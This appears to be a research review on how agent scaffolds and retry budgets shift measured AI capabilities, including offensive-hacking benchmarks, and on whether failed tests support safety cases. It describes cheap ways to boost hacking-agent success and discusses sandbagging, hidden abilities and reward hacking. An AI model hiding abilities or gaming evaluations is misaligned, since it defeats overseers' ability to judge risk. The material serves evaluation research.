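Memory limits can have the same effect as missing tools. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to about 20,000 tokens of context, which is very little for a long programming task. The original scaffold gave the model the whole conversation in order. A revised version shortened old tool results as the context filled up, and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger context window, the two versions scored about the same on the same tasks.

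Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about their own comparisons, which mostly use one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline. They note that many of the alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline without tool use.

Most of these experiments compare scaffolds that were available at about the same time, but an inability argument also needs to cover the scaffolds people build later. The most direct evidence is a 2026 study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, which Liu and Han summarise. It tested 35 consecutive releases of one coding scaffold with the same model. The score did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

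This is reassuring, but it covers only one product and ordinary programming. Its developers were also improving it for paying users, who may care more about convenience than about benchmark scores. Zheng and colleagues tried a more focused approach, a program called Meta-Harness that automatically rewrites a scaffold to raise its score. It improved one of the weaker scaffolds by 3 to 7 points. They warn that this is not a fair comparison, because Meta-Harness tuned the scaffold on the same tasks they used for the final score. An attacker with one particular target might also be able to tune a scaffold on that target, so the result may be less misleading in that case.

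*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that returns diminish as scaffolds become more complex. It cites mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that reportedly solves over 74% of a standard set of software problems. The study calls diminishing returns a guiding intuition and does not test it.

A standard benchmark may also be too easy to show what a better scaffold could add. In the experiments by Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93–95% of the easier tasks with every scaffold, which left almost no room for improvement. Liu and Han still found no clear difference on the 45 hardest tasks, where the model solved between 36 and 38. But the model can already do most of these tasks, so the results are a poor guide to how much a better scaffold would help on tasks it usually fails.

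### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The average in Arjmandi's study combines two opposite results. With Anthropic's scaffold, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower than with the neutral one on tasks that involved changing an existing codebase, but 23.7 points higher on programming-contest problems. There were only 19 contest problems, so the true advantage on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 45 points. But the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

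Scaffolds may also help more when a task is unlike anything in the model's training. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a small change to an agent's instructions in three settings. The change raised average scores in all four versions of ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent has to figure out how an unfamiliar game works, and in seven of eight comparisons on mazes. Its effects on command-line tasks were small and mixed. A plausible reason is that developers train their models heavily on command-line work, so the models have already learned most of what the instructions could add.

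This matters for dangerous skills because developers have less reason to train models on them. METR noted in 2024 that such skills might be further from the tasks OpenAI had already optimised for, so easy improvements might remain. If so, experiments on software problems would underestimate what a scaffold could add to an attack that combines unfamiliar steps. The concern is probably weaker for hacking, because hacking draws on a lot of ordinary programming and the published hacking benchmarks provide more direct evidence.

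The best scaffold can also depend on the field. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks with both Claude Code and Codex. Neither scaffold was consistently better, and the effect of switching scaffolds varied between models and between biology, chemistry and physics.

### Equal scores on different tasks

Two scaffolds can have the same average score while solving different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, but between them the five solved 184. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks with at least one of six scaffolds and only 5 with all six.

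Some of the 37 extra problems that GPT-4o solved with the other scaffolds probably reflect luck, because running the best scaffold five times would also solve more problems than running it once. Liu and Han looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably solves and another doesn't. For two Qwen models, they examined tasks on which only one of a pair of scaffolds succeeded in each of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five of these tasks, and a different one succeeded each time on seven.

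For an inability argument, though, it hardly matters whether the extra successes came from the scaffold or from luck, because in either case GPT-4o could solve at least 184 of the problems, not just 147.

Testing with a single scaffold can even make the less capable model look better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how far different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 for a web-browsing test, a very uncertain figure, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. A developer who argues that a new model is safe because it scored below an older one should therefore check that it also scores lower with other scaffolds.

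### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

There are good reasons to expect a better scaffold to add less to more capable models. A capable model can work around a missing tool, for example by writing a small program to replace it, and can notice that its plan is failing. Developers also train newer models to do some of what scaffolds used to provide, such as reasoning before acting.

The results from Yao and colleagues support this view. Across their ten models, those with higher average scores varied less from scaffold to scaffold, and the pattern held when they left out Qwen3.8-27B. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reports a similar pattern in data from Ramp, a business software company. Ramp tested models with the scaffolds designed for them and with a generic one that only ran commands. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% with its own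 scaffold and 73.0% with the generic one, and Opus 5.5 did slightly better with the generic one. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, fell from 52.4% to 42.6%.

The analysis covers only 13 models, and the relationship falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A model's general ability explained about 30% of the variation, so other factors must matter too. For example, Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same score on micjm's ability index, but Muse Wonder lost less than a point with the generic scaffold, while Terra lost almost ten.

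Starace predicted before running the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, the three Anthropic models fit this prediction once Starace left out the failed runs. The gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus gained the most.

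The benefit also persists with some newer models. The changed instructions in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* helped on unfamiliar games and mazes with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models that Yao and colleagues tested. In their experiments, Sol's average score changed little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points. Partial credit can hide this kind of difference, which would matter more in an attack that fails unless every step works.

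Two effects of scaffolds could together explain these findings. A scaffold's flaws hold back weak models more, since strong ones can often work around them. But a useful feature may help a strong model just as much, or more, if the model is already close to solving the task and needs only a plan or a second look. On easy tasks, strong models have little left to gain, so a better scaffold barely raises their scores. This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. If it is correct, the small gaps for strong models on familiar benchmarks are weak evidence that scaffolds would add little on tasks at the edge of their ability, which are the ones that matter when a system is near a capability threshold.

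Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will probably remain at least as important as they are now. They also consider the possibility that future models will build whatever tools they need, making elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. Even that would not help an inability argument much, because a model that can write its own scaffold could improve its performance without a programmer's help.

### Fitting a scaffold to a model

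How much a scaffold helps depends on how well it suits the particular model, as well as on the model's general ability. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds on the 445 easier tasks. Some of the model's responses reached the maximum length and stopped partway through. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the OpenCode attempts, 34 ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

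With a longer limit, the number of successful attempts on the tasks where this problem had occurred rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although this could be chance. The increase is too small to explain the full gap, so OpenCode probably had other problems with this model. It did not have them with every model, since with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

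Even a model's settings can change which scaffold is best. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hardest tasks fell by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly with Claude Code and OpenCode.

Training can create similar dependencies. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Models without this fine-tuning varied much less. An evaluator who tests a model only in an unfamiliar scaffold could therefore miss much of its ability, even if that scaffold works very well for other models. Testing in the developer's own scaffold isn't always enough either, because Opus 4.8 did worse with Anthropic's scaffold on some of Arjmandi's tasks.

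### Costs can change more than scores

Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records each agent's cost and accuracy. In some cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one designed for the test cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold each year, so in those cases the new scaffold reduced costs as much as roughly two years of progress in models. But they warn that scaffolds designed for one test might not do as well on other tasks.

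Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. This figure may be too high because the two scaffolds record tokens differently, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause of the gap. Yao and colleagues compared the same scaffolds on another set of tasks and found that OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose.

Liu and Han found smaller cost differences between scaffolds, and the size of the difference depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent sometimes needed more steps and kept the whole conversation, so with one model it used more tokens than any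 other scaffold.

Cost affects safety because it determines how many attempts an attacker can afford. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt. With enough money for ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If a new scaffold cost a tenth as much per attempt, the same money would buy 100 attempts and raise that chance to 63%, even though the agent would get the same score on a test that allows one attempt per task.

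### Additions that make an agent worse

Expanding a scaffold does not always help. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* starts with a small scaffold and adds tools, written guidance or specialist agents in stages, without changing the model. It then repeats tasks from earlier stages to see whether the agent can still do them. Agents often did worse on these tasks after an expansion, and the largest fall, 34.7%, came from adding specialist agents.

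A longer list of tools gives the model more opportunities to choose the wrong one. Written guidance helps only if the model finds the right document and follows it. Specialist agents need something to divide up the work and combine the results. Context management can also keep information from the model. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs with one model, and in 38 of them the scaffold Nanobot replaced tool results with a short notice before the model had seen them. In one of these 38 runs, the agent kept rereading small sections of code and did not start writing its solution until its 46th request to the model.

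These failures are a problem for evaluators who assume that the scaffold with the most features brings out a model's best performance. They offer less protection against attackers, who can remove any addition that makes their agent worse. Evaluators can likewise test simple scaffolds alongside elaborate ones and use the best result.

### Safety scores

Scaffolds may affect a model's measured safety less than they affect its skills. According to Starace, a large study by Gringras (2026) tested six leading models in four deployment set-ups and found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the test format stayed the same.

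*BAITBENCH* (2026) found something similar for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a shortcut to get a high score instead of doing the task properly. When two models switched from their own scaffolds to OpenCode, the rate of reward hacking rose from 51% to 58% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only about 100 comparisons per model, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

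## Have published test results been overturned by later tooling?

Yes, researchers have used better tooling to raise several benchmark scores that people had read as signs of limited ability. In the best-documented case, one model went from solving half of a set of school-level hacking exercises to solving more than nine in ten after researchers improved its scaffold. But none of the cases below involves a model crossing a developer's safety threshold because of tooling alone.

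### From 40% to 95% on school-level hacking

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 tasks they used, and took this as a sign of weak hacking skills. That September, Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, a scaffold that gave the agent interactive security tools.

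Three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%, with a simpler scaffold (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024). They left out 15 tasks, mostly because these relied on online resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA failed all 15, its 72 successes would be 85% of the other 85 tasks, so Palisade's lead may be much smaller than it looks.

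The four scores come from different models as well as different scaffolds. Turtayev and colleagues also ran several models with a close copy of the original scaffold, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

| Model | Scaffold | Attempts allowed | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
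| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Improved | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview planning | Improved | 5 | 81 |

The improved scaffold made the biggest difference. GPT-4o solved 36 more tasks with it, a gain of 42 percentage points, even though it had half as many attempts. Repeated attempts with the original scaffold added 13 tasks for GPT-4 and 17 for GPT-4o. Of the newer models, o1-preview solved nine more tasks than GPT-4, but GPT-4o solved 14 fewer.

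The original scaffold showed the model only its last five actions, cut each result to 500 characters and stopped after ten actions. The improved scaffold kept the whole history, allowed 30 turns and came with more security software. It also made the model reason before each action, write a plan partway through and give its commands in a fixed format.

Turtayev and colleagues thought that reasoning before each action helped most. They tested the other features by removing them one at a time. Restoring the old way of reading the model's commands lowered the score by eight tasks, while removing either the extra software or the plan lowered it by three. Differences of two or three tasks could easily be chance. The features probably compensated for one another, since no single removal came close to undoing the gain of 36.

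GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in both the 2023 test and Palisade's rerun, so the first score was probably a fair measurement of that agent. It would have been a mistake, though, to treat that score as a limit on what language models could do. Palisade tested only OpenAI's models, so we can't tell how much a better scaffold would have raised Gemini 1.0's score.

Some of the models may have seen the answers in training. Palisade's agents occasionally submitted the flag from a different task. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it still got nine right, though seven of those nine tasks may have been easy. Memorised answers might explain part of the gap between OpenAI's models and Gemini, but they are a poor explanation for GPT-4o's rise from 43 to 79, because the model had the same training in both tests.

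Turtayev and colleagues describe a similar reversal on a harder kind of task. In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which language models did badly. By June, Google's Project Zero security team had used a better scaffold to raise the score from 5% to 100% on one type of software flaw and from 24% to 76% on another.

### What eight GPU-hours can buy

Palisade's researchers improved their agent by hand over several weeks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve an agent automatically, with no outside help and no stronger model to learn from. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and a budget of eight GPU-hours (one advanced AI chip running for eight hours), which would cost less than $36 to rent.

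Researchers tried five changes to an agent and found that the best one improved performance on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks in one attempt. After ten rounds in which the model revised its prompt and tried again, it solved 81%, an increase of 23 percentage points.

The average number of failures shows how much each change helped:

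| Change | Tasks failed, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| None (two estimates) | 15.1 and 16.2 |
| 30 steps per attempt instead of 20 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 33 of the agent's own successful runs | 16.8 |
| Having the model redesign its scaffold | 13.2 |
| Ten attempts | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, revising the prompt after each failure | 6.7 |

Wei and colleagues rank prompt revision as the most dangerous change, but most of its benefit seems to have come from repeated attempts, since ten attempts with an unchanged prompt did almost as well. Wei and colleagues also report that fine-tuning helped, although these counts show no improvement from it.

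The model solved 81% of the tasks within ten attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 58% chance of success, it would have solved practically all of them, but it hardly ever solved some of the tasks. Wei and colleagues describe this pattern with the curve *R* ≈ exp(−*a* × *k*^(−*b*)), where *R* is the share of tasks solved within *k* attempts and *a* and *b* are positive constants. Their results for one and ten attempts give *a* ≈ 0.54 and *b* ≈ 0.40. The curve then predicts 75% for five attempts, which matches their measurement. It also predicts about 87% for 33 attempts, the most the budget would allow, so extra attempts keep helping but each one adds less.

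Hacking tasks suit this approach because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked. Wei writes in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that success "is unambiguous". This signal lets a model learn which prompts and scaffolds work without a human marking its attempts. Attackers can also make money from a success, so they may be willing to spend far more than $36.

The improvement of more than 40% applies only to attackers who can retry freely. They can do so on a copy of a program, but a live system may lock the account or alert its owners. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one attempt in such cases. The attacker could still give the model more steps, fine-tune it or redesign the scaffold beforehand, but the best of these changes prevented only about three failures out of 36.

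The gains may also be smaller on harder tasks. Wei and colleagues tested extra attempts and extra steps on two harder sets of tasks. Extra attempts raised the scores on both, but extra steps made very little difference. The agent failed an average of 38.0 of the 40 Cybench challenges with 10 steps and 37.5 with 30.

Developers' own tests already include some of these changes. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts per task when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini. Neither company had the model revise its prompts between attempts, but the results above suggest that retries alone would have produced most of the gain.

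### From below 1% to 99.9% on unfamiliar games

A more recent reversal happened on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games created by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation presents its benchmarks as a measure of the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence. Agents are scored on how many levels they complete and how efficiently they do so compared with people. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026.

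Part of that gap came from the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold. That scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced long conversations with summaries, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

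OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers largely accepted its point. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings were fair as long as they were available to all customers and companies reported them clearly.

The organisers then found an even larger effect with a newer model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score on a set of games that are not fully public was 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning. At the lowest setting with reasoning turned on, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The reasoning-preserving scaffold was also cheaper to run.

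Newer models probably account for most of the rise from below 1% to 62.7%, and the scaffold for the rest. ARC Prize chose the standard scaffold to compare every company's models under the same minimal conditions. But scores from such a test can be far below what a model could achieve with the software its developer provides. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

### Can models improve their own scaffolds?

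OpenAI's engineers could find the problem because they knew how their models handled memory. Tooling could improve much faster if models could reliably find such problems themselves. Having a model redesign its own scaffold helped a little in the hacking experiment, and a much larger study tested the same idea on ARC-AGI-3.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had each model write a complete scaffold and play five practice games with it. The model then revised its scaffold twice, each time after reading the records of its practice games. No human edited the code. They also tested every version on 20 held-out games, from which the models received no feedback. They used nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, with three independent runs of each. Testing three versions from each of the 27 runs on all 25 games gave 2,025 evaluations.

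The two revisions raised the average score, on a 0–100 scale, by 8.4 points on the practice games but only 2.8 points on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average effect could be zero. It could also be large enough to matter, because a study of this size reliably detects only average changes of about 6.5 points or more.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Nine of the 27 runs gained at least five points on the held-out games, and three lost at least five. One scaffold written by GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 29 to 54 points after Sol changed how it managed memory and limited its actions. Another fell from 44 to 22 when Sol's revisions cut its costs by about three-quarters. Re-evaluating an unchanged scaffold typically moved its score by about four points, so many of the smaller changes may be noise.

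The models were poor at judging when to keep the previous version, an option they had at every stage but never used. When Lehmann and Vahdati picked the version with the best practice score from each run, the average held-out gain rose to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. An attacker would have good reason to do something similar, by trying each version on practice targets and using the best.

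Other experiments also suggest that models need a way to reject bad revisions. Lehmann and Vahdati cite SEAGym, a study in which an agent completed 39 of 40 scaffold updates while its test score fell by 14.5 points. In another, RRSI, strict rules for accepting changes led to gains that carried over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the model looks for patterns in its failures, proposes small changes, and keeps a change only if tests show that it has not broken anything. The paper is more optimistic that agents can help reshape their own scaffolds.

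For now, people are much better at building scaffolds than the models in the ARC-AGI-3 study. After two revisions, the scaffolds that Claude Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged 40 points on the held-out games. With Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and Vahdati had earlier helped develop, the same model at the same reasoning setting scored 100 on every public game. The comparison favours Tycho because its developers used all the public games when choosing between versions. Even so, evaluators who relied on Opus 5 to build and tune its own scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model.

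### How far published evaluations lag behind

Researchers could correct the scores on InterCode-CTF and ARC-AGI-3 because they reran the same tests. Most published evaluations are not rerun, and many cover models that were already behind the best ones at the time of testing.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They compared each paper's model with the most capable one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on that scale, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

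The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with accessible full text gave a test date, and the researchers had to estimate the rest. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have exaggerated the gap, or authors careful enough to report a date may also have chosen newer models.

The index measures the lag in models, not the effect of a poor scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor separately checked whether papers reported their settings. Among papers on reasoning models with accessible full text, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A reader could easily conclude that AI can't do something when only an old model without tools had failed at it.

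Several small shortcomings in a test can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine settings that each preserve 95% of a system's performance would together preserve only 63%. The calculation assumes that the effects are independent, and they warn that in practice one setting can make up for another.

The auditors don't claim that any particular paper reached the wrong conclusion, since a newer model might have failed as well. Their audit covers academic research, so it can't show how far developers' own safety tests lag, especially since developers have access to their newest models and academics may not. The audit is more relevant to governments and outside reviewers who rely on published research to judge what AI systems can do.

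### Benchmark scores and safety thresholds

Showing that tooling alone moved a model past a safety threshold would require a model that fell short in the original test and then passed with the same weights and a better scaffold. InterCode-CTF and ARC-AGI-3 don't provide this evidence, because a model can solve school-level exercises or puzzle games and still be unable to attack a well-defended network.

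The closest case in this report is Astra, which OpenAI found to meet its Critical cyber threshold "with the right tools and access". The wording suggests that tools mattered, but OpenAI had not previously concluded that Astra was below the threshold. The later tests therefore settled an open question and did not overturn a finding of inability.

Such a case could also go unnoticed. Developers have more reason to test their next model than to retest an old one, and outsiders often cannot run the private tests that safety decisions depend on. Gemini 3 Pro, which finished none of the challenges in Google DeepMind's newer set of cyber tests, would be a good candidate for a rerun. The company could measure directly how much of that failure came from the tooling by retesting the same model with a current scaffold.

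## When does a failed test still show that a system cannot do something?

A failed test is good evidence of inability if the testers came close to the best performance anyone could get from the model, or if the model fell so far short that better software would not let it pass. Developers have to argue for one or the other, because they test a few agents but make a claim about every agent that people might build on the same model.

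### From one score to the best score

Let *s*(M, S, B) be the score of model M with scaffold S and budget B. The budget includes the number of attempts and the amount of text the model may write. If T is the capability threshold, expressed as a score, and the testers used scaffold S₀ and budget B₀, a failed test means that

*s*(M, S₀, B₀) < T.

The safety claim is that

max *s*(M, S, B) < T,

where the maximum covers every scaffold and budget that anyone can use with M during the deployment window.

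If attackers can also use S₀ and B₀, the maximum covers the tested combination, so it is at least as high as the test score. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what people can do with the model, but no upper bound without further assumptions.

New scaffolds cannot lower the maximum score people can get from a model, because the old ones still work. Many new scaffolds are worse than what people already have. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that a scaffold that splits up a task and merges the results lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by 1 to 38 points, depending on the model. Anyone who wanted a better score could use something else. The maximum falls only if people lose access to the model, for instance because the developer withdraws it or limits how much they can use it.

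Suppose the threshold is 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and three scaffolds produce these scores:

| Scaffold | Available | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Before the test | 18% | 29% |
| Planner | Before the test | 26% | 38% |
| Notebook | Three months after release | 41% | 57% |

The developer tests Loop and Planner with one attempt per task and reports a best score of 26%. An attacker who makes ten attempts could reach 38%, but that is still below 50%, so the safety claim is true on the day of release. Three months later, somebody publishes Notebook and the best score rises to 57%. The claim is now false, although the weights are the same and every measurement was correct. With a bigger testing budget, the developer would have found the first 12 points of the increase, but not the other 19, because Notebook did not exist yet.

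### How much evidence is a failure?

Repeated failures put an upper limit on an agent's success rate, but only for the set-up that was tested. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a standard rule to calculate this limit. If a model never succeeds in 128 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends up to about 3/128, or 2.3%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would still have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

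To draw a conclusion about the model itself, testers need to know how likely their methods were to reveal a dangerous skill if it was there. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Suppose a test produces a harmful result with probability *q*₁ if the model is dangerous and *q*₀ if it is acceptably safe. After *n* independent tests with no harmful result, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

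[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a single clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, so an initial estimate of 50% falls to 10%. If the testers' methods are weaker and *q*₁ is only 0.3, the same result lowers the estimate only to about 44%.

If a skill appears only with a scaffold that nobody has invented yet, today's testers will see the same failures whether or not the model has the potential for that skill. In that case, *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and no number of failed tests changes the odds. Kaur similarly finds that, for rare harms, a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is incapable "under any elicitation procedure".

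### Can evaluations ever set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a failed test cannot show that a system is unable to do something. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance, and more training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn a failure into a success. The paper's main example is the security test on which Project Zero's researchers raised a score from 5% to 100%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 71% on the first attempt with the new scaffold, so the scaffold accounted for 66 of the 95 points gained and repeated attempts for the rest.

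Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. Testers don't need to find everything a model could do if they can get more out of it than any attacker can. They may be able to do this because they have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a government's hackers, and they cannot easily find out how good those hackers are because the information is secret. Testers also lose most of their advantage if attackers obtain the weights.

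The exception doesn't cover an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had discovered and might also hide them. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, uses a mathematical model to show why further testing might not expose hidden abilities. A system that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws could ignore some of what it notices and answer exactly as a weaker system would, so no test of behaviour could distinguish the two. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour depends on the assumption that the system is cooperating. The proof does not show that any actual system could work out such an imitation.

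Testers usually fine-tune a model to counter deliberate underperformance, but fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a skill. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If testers train it only on exact mathematical solutions, it may switch to a method it is worse at. The paper also suggests comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model that suddenly does worse on a dangerous task may be sandbagging.

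Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test cannot prove an upper bound. They also say that a failure alone is not strong evidence that a system lacks a capability, which is reasonable for a quick test with one scaffold but too pessimistic for a thorough one. If a model still scores 2% after testers have tried several good scaffolds, fine-tuning and many attempts, it probably lacks the skill for now. METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex suggests that switching from a well-developed scaffold to another existing one can add little. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", which seems more accurate than a general rule in either direction.

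### What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "can". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to define a capability. Under one definition, a model can add if it reliably gives correct sums for a specified set of inputs. Under the other, it can add if some part of its network carries out addition, even if that part is rarely active. A failed test is direct evidence only about the inputs the testers used, and much weaker evidence about whether the network contains a skill that other inputs would bring out.

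Philosophers have often held that being able to do something means that you would succeed if you tried. Some have adapted this idea to AI models, saying that a model has an ability if there are some conditions, including prompts and tools, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as trying to do a task, with or without conscious intention, if the task is the best explanation of its output. Testers can check this by changing the task. If a model is trying to exploit a flaw in a website, for example, its attack should change when the testers move the flaw to another page, and stay the same when they only change the company's logo.

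This analysis gives testers a reason not to count refusals as evidence of inability. A model that declines to attack a website has not tried, so its zero score doesn't measure its skill. The analysis also explains why ability is easier to establish than inability, since testers can show ability by finding one set of conditions in which the model succeeds but have to rule out success under every set to show inability.

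The definition needs some limit on what the conditions may include. A scaffold could contain a complete attack program that the model only has to start, and it would be odd to say that the model has the ability to hack. For safety, how much difference the model makes matters more than whether the ability is the model's own. If the program works just as well without the model, releasing the model adds little danger.

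Reliability matters less for safety than it does in ordinary talk about ability. We wouldn't usually say that a person can pick locks if they succeed once in fifty tries, but that success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

What a failed test shows also depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the whole agent. Mahran points out that either choice is legitimate. If the system is the model, a scaffold is part of the input, so success with a new scaffold shows what the model could already do. If the system is the whole agent, a new scaffold creates a different system, and the old test result remains true of the old one. It is a mistake to test one agent and then make the claim about the model. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a claim about capabilities that omits how testers elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

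### Are the gains from scaffolds too small to matter?

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that fine-tuning and careful engineering can make capability evaluations reliable. The post defends responsible scaling policies, under which a developer stops building more powerful models when tests reveal skills it cannot yet handle safely. In an online exchange that year, David Krueger objected that new elicitation techniques arrive often and unpredictably, and that a system with tools may do much more than the language model inside it. Krueger thought that testers' special access was unlikely to make up for competing with "the entire world's ingenuity".

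Hubinger conceded that the original claim was probably too strong, but said that scaffolds did not usually improve performance much, especially compared with building larger models. For instance, Hubinger thought that asking a model to reason step by step did not help much on most tasks.

That example is out of date, since developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. The general claim has held up better. In Liu and Han's experiments, switching models changed twice as many results as switching scaffolds did. In METR's test of GPT-4, OpenAI's further training added about three times as many points as a better scaffold did. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's 2024 work for the opposite conclusion, that elicitation matters much more than the model version. The disagreement may depend partly on whether a developer's further training counts as elicitation. Exceptions to the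 general claim can also be large, as in Palisade's hacking tests, where a new scaffold raised GPT-4o's score by 42 points.

Even if the claim is true, the comparison with larger models gives a safety case little support. A developer that trains a larger model will normally test it before release. But when somebody publishes a better scaffold, the old model is already in use, and a small gain can push it over the threshold without anyone running a new test. Hubinger's reply therefore supports a safety case only for models far below the threshold.

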